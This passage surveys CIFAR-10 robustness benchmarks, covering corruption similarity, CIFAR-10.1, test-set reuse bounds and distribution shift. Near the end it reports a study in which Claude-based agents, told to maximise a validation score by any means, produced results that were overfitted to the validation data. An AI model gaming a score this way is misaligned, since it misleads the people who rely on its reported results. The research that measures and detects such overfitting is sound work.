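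Researchers measured how similar two image changes were by comparing their average effects on a network's internal features. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when at least some of the altered training images resembled the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6).

Next they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in the benchmark. Before looking at any other method's results, they chose the severities so that the new set would be about as hard as the old one for a network with standard training. The last column below shows how much of each method's advantage over standard training remained on the new set.

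| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on new corruptions | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, lost most of its benefit on the new corruptions. It had beaten AutoAugment on the original corruptions but did worse than AutoAugment on the new ones. The criticism therefore holds for part of the progress, though AugMix still made far fewer errors than standard training. The record by Siedel and colleagues shows a similar drop, from 93.54% on the original corruptions to 88.4% on the new ones.

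Mintun and colleagues recommend developing methods on one group of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar group. They think the four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich are too similar to the other 15 to be used for development. This similarity also weakens a check by Kireev and colleagues, who tuned their methods on the 15 test corruptions and found that tuning on validation corruptions gave the same results.

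Some researchers train on the benchmark's own corruptions. *AR2* (2025) repairs networks using these corruptions at severity 3, then tests them at all five severities. Its results measure how well a network handles corruption types it has already seen, so they are not comparable with those of methods that follow the original rule against training on the test corruptions.

### Recent uses and models that adapt

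Scores also differ because researchers use different parts of CIFAR-10-C. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all 19 corruptions, including the four meant for development. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses nine corruptions, only at severity 3. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports each corruption separately and warns against reading its results as "a single global robustness claim". Its method's error ranges from 24.0% on brightness to 55.1% on impulse noise.

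CIFAR-10-C is also a common test for models that adjust themselves to incoming pictures while in use, without seeing the labels. One simple method takes the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal values and replaces those stored during training with averages from the new pictures. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in this area by testing only at severity 5. Unlike a fixed classifier, an adapting model can learn about the damage from the test pictures, so its score measures something different from the leaderboard's, even on the same pictures.

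### From simulated damage to real pictures

Simulated corruptions are useful in practice only if robustness to them carries over to changes that occur naturally. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined this with 204 ImageNet models. More accurate models usually do better on any new test set, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

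ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test set. The function β gives the accuracy on the changed set expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. A model that scores two percentage points higher than expected has an effective robustness of two points.

Effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, as CIFAR-10.1 is for CIFAR-10. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

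In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed an early version of this conclusion. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. AugMix combined with another augmentation method reduced error on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 53.2%. But neither method helped much when the pictures came from a different place. A network trained on North American shop fronts misclassified 27.2% of similar pictures and 56.7% of French ones, and AugMix reduced the error on the French pictures only to 55.4%.

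The two positions partly agree. In the later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues confirmed that the combined method gives substantial effective robustness on the renditions, though some models with more training data did better. Mintun and colleagues suggest that simulated corruptions predict results on real pictures when the simulated and real changes look alike. That would fit the success on blurry photographs and the failure on French shop fronts, which differ in architecture and design rather than image quality.

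## Tests on newly collected images and the charge of overfitting

Researchers can also test a CIFAR-10 classifier on new, undamaged photographs of the same ten classes. The results help to judge a common charge, that the field has overfitted to CIFAR-10. The charge can mean three different things:

- Models fit the 10,000 test images. Researchers have compared models on these images for years, so they may have picked some that do well on them partly by luck.
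- Models fit the process that produced the images. They may do well on anything from the same source but worse on other pictures of the same objects.
- The research agenda fits one dataset. Methods that win on CIFAR-10 may not be the best ones for other data.

### Why reusing a test set is risky

Any test score includes some luck, since a different draw of 10,000 pictures would give a slightly different result. If researchers fix k models before seeing the test set, a standard bound limits the luck for all of them at once. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give it in a form that applies here. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's test error lies within

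ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its true error, where n is the number of test pictures. For 1,000 models, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(40,000) is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, and the square root is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The number of models matters surprisingly little. The bound is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million.

The calculation adds up each model's chance of a misleading score, so the list of models must not depend on the test pictures. It does depend on them when researchers look at one score before designing the next model, because other pictures could have led them to other models. The error can then grow in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(log(k)/n) for k models and n pictures, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). For 1,000 models and 10,000 pictures, √(k/n)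 is about 0.32, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

A simple attack shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures in two classes, and an attacker submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Each scores close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The attacker reverses the answers of those below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will score about 60% on these pictures but only 50% on any others. Researchers don't ordinarily do this, but they do use test scores to decide what to try next, and theory alone isn't enough to determine how much harm that does.

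### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues measured the harm by repeating the original selection with unused pictures from the same source. They took the 25 most common search terms in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One author took the role of the student labellers, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each term and then choosing about 9,000 suitable new ones. A second author removed any that were unclear or broke the original instructions. They drew about 2,000 of the rest at random, matching the original mix of search terms, and replaced near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the set, now called CIFAR-10.1, was finished.

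They then tested 30 models, using code that others had already published for all the deep networks. These are five of the results:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |

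All 30 models lost between 4 and 15 points, but their order hardly changed, and none moved more than four places. A straight line fits the results well, with both accuracies in percent:

new accuracy = 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.51

For Shake-Shake with Cutout, the line predicts 1.62 × 97.1 − 65.51 = 91.8%, slightly below the 93.0% it actually scored.

Later models had a larger lead over earlier ones on the new images than on the old test set. Shake-Shake with Cutout was 3.6 percentage points ahead of ResNet-110 on the old set and 7.8 points ahead on the new one. If later models had owed their higher scores to luck with the old test images, their lead should have shrunk, so Recht and colleagues found no sign of test-set overfitting.

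The steep line is weaker evidence than it looks. Less accurate models lose more accuracy on harder images, so the line could be steep even if the best scores included a little luck. The new test set is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the best model's accuracy runs from 91.8% to 94.0%, which is too wide to reveal overfitting of a few tenths of a point. But the results do rule out the possibility that much of the progress on CIFAR-10 was luck.

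### Where the drop came from

Recht and colleagues checked several explanations for the lower scores:

- Sampling error is too small. The 95% interval is only about ±1.2 points for the new set and is narrower still for the old one.
- Near-duplicates between the old test set and the training set explain at most one point.
- Retuning hardly helped. The group tried 175 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay for a VGG network, and the best raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.25% to 85.84%.
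- The new pictures were not unrecognizable. The group looked at those that most models got wrong and found that people could recognize them all.
- Training on some of the new pictures made little difference. With 1,010 of them added to the training set, the VGG network scored 85.06% and 85.36% on the other half in two trials, compared with 84.9% before.

Recht and colleagues took the last result as evidence against a large distribution shift. The test is weak because the added images made up only 2% of the training set.

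The group also checked more directly for overfitting to the official test set. They moved its images into the training set and held out a fifth of the original training images for testing, repeating this for each fifth. Shake-Shake with Cutout scored between 97.2% and 97.4% on the held-out images, compared with 97.1% on the official test set. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0%. If choosing models by their official test scores had inflated those scores much, both networks should have done worse on the held-out images.

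That left a small distribution shift as the likely cause. To show how such a shift could lower every score but keep the ranking, Recht and colleagues imagined a test set made of easy and hard pictures. Suppose errors are five times as common on hard pictures, which make up 10% of the old set and 30% of the new one. A model that gets 5% of the easy pictures wrong has an error rate of 7% on the old set and 11% on the new one. For a model that gets 2% of them wrong, the error rates are 2.8% and 4.4%. Both models do worse, and the better model's lead grows from 4.2 points to 6.6. The real shift must be more complicated, because this one multiplies every model's error rate by the same factor, while the actual factors ranged from about 1.7 to 3.

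A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the argument in a formula:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is a model's error, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they came from. The three brackets measure test-set overfitting, distribution shift and sampling error, in that order. One model's results can't separate the first two, so the comparison between earlier and later models matters.

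The 2019 paper also added a stronger CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the fitted line became slightly steeper (new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7). On a new test set for ImageNet, models lost 11 to 14 points, and the slope was 1.11. CIFAR-10 showed no more overfitting than ImageNet, although researchers had probably tuned more models on it because experiments take less compute. Recht and colleagues also gave a more specific explanation than before. They attributed the drops to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

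### Pictures from other sources

CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so it is only a mild test of whether models have fitted to how the images were chosen. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at several other sets with the same or compatible classes. R² in the table measures how closely the models follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit.

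| Test set | Origin | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Reproduction of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Another reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| STL-10 | Separate benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |

The linear fits use a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. On CIFAR-10.2, even models trained on 1% of the usual training images fell on the fitted line. A CIFAR-10 score is therefore a good guide to which of two models will do better on other images of these classes, unless their scores are very close, but a poor guide to the accuracy either will reach.

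Miller and colleagues also tested how much of the drop comes from training on CIFAR-10. They used networks trained only on ImageNet to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These networks lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than models trained on CIFAR-10 do, but they still lost some. After further training on CIFAR-10, they fell back onto the usual line relating accuracy on the two test sets. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from fitting the original pictures, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. People do about equally well on the originals and the reproductions.

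The pattern has exceptions. With Gaussian noise added to the test images, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The pattern fails completely under deliberate attacks. Of the three networks that Mądry's group compared, the one with the lowest clean accuracy was by far the most robust to PGD.

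### Why reuse has done so little harm

The lack of test-set overfitting surprised even people who run machine-learning competitions. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) now consider leakage a more important danger than overfitting when evaluating generative AI. Leakage occurs when a model gains information about the test data that it should not have.

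One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. When two models are right and wrong on the same pictures, a test set that happens to favor one also favors the other, so testing the second adds little further chance of a misleadingly high score. Mania and colleagues compared 20 network designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10, with a mean accuracy of 96.8%. If their errors were independent, two such models would be both right or both wrong on 93.8% of pictures, but the actual figure was 97.5%. Given this similarity, researchers could test about ten times as many models with the same guarantee, or 16,000 times as many under a stronger assumption about how errors overlap. These multipliers apply to models fixed in advance, however, so they only partly explain why years of adaptive reuse of the test set caused so little overfitting.

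In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of deliberately using the test set to choose a network's settings. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets. Each time, they trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and weight decay. They then compared the test accuracy of the version that did best on the validation set with that of the version that did best on the test set.

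Choosing by test accuracy inflated the average score of the eight architectures by 0.08 to 0.18 points and left their ranking unchanged. It produced no gain in 48% of the repetitions, nearly always because both methods chose the same version. The inflation was about half the normal variation between repetitions, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10.1, where the versions chosen by the two methods averaged 86.12% and 86.16%.

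An inflation of 0.1 points is harmless when models differ by a whole point, but it could change the ranking of methods that are almost tied. It also favours researchers who tune on test data over those who don't. Fregonara and colleagues therefore want researchers to report such tuning openly. They note that they studied one random search at a time, not years of reuse by many groups that learn from each other's results.

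In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, which is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They used AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, that write and run their own training code. On CIFAR-10, one agent tried many approaches and saw each model's accuracy on half of the official test set. Whenever it reached a new best accuracy, another agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent then had to reproduce the result using only the prompt and the training images.

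The fresh agent matched the original accuracy to within 5% at seven of eight such points, with either prompt length. A few dozen tokens can describe a network and its training settings, but they can't hold much information about 5,000 individual pictures. But at 94% accuracy, a 5% margin is 4.7 points, so the comparison could only detect severe overfitting.

The method did detect overfitting when Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced it. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. Across eight tasks, 38 of 102 results were more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data, and fresh agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of the 38.

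In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. With at most 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers leading to a seventh improvement. The test pictures can affect the agent's choices only through these answers, so the standard bound applies again if k counts sequences instead of models. The final CIFAR-10 model scored 93.9%, and a sharper version of the bound puts its true accuracy within 2.5 points of that score.

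This protection depends on a single definition of "best". *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria, which users can weight as they like. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed for a reliable best score grows only like log k. Once the number of criteria also grows like log k, the required size can grow like √k, as in the worst case for adaptive reuse.

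Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the attack received only new record scores, it produced a false winner, meaning a submission that ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data, in 49% of trials on average. When it received separate task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the average rose to 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often false winners arise in normal development, and they did not test CIFAR-10. Robustness research on CIFAR-10 may be more prone to this problem than ordinary accuracy research, since it also reports results for several kinds of adversarial attack and 15 corruptions.

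### Reliance on one dataset

Even if CIFAR-10 scores are accurate, the field may be developing methods that suit CIFAR-10 better than other data. The tests by Miller and colleagues provide little evidence on this, because every set they used to evaluate CIFAR-10 models contained the same kinds of objects. Researchers have to retrain a method on other data to find out whether it carries over.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the choice of benchmark tasks alone can significantly change which methods look best. A method may therefore win because it suits the chosen tasks rather than because it is generally better. Each benchmark also reflects a view of what matters, so they warn that relying on it could bias the direction of research.

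Robustness gains on CIFAR-10 carry over to other datasets only in some cases. In experiments by Kireev's group, adversarial training with a well-chosen perturbation limit clearly helped on CIFAR-10-C but made almost no difference on corrupted ImageNet images. The vision-transformer method of Wu's group carried over from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but the two datasets are so similar that this is an easy test.

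Results from ImageNet are more encouraging. Miller and colleagues cite Kornblith and others, who found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on various other image tasks after further training on them. A similar result for CIFAR-10 would need its own evidence, because ImageNet has about 24 times as many training pictures and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each.
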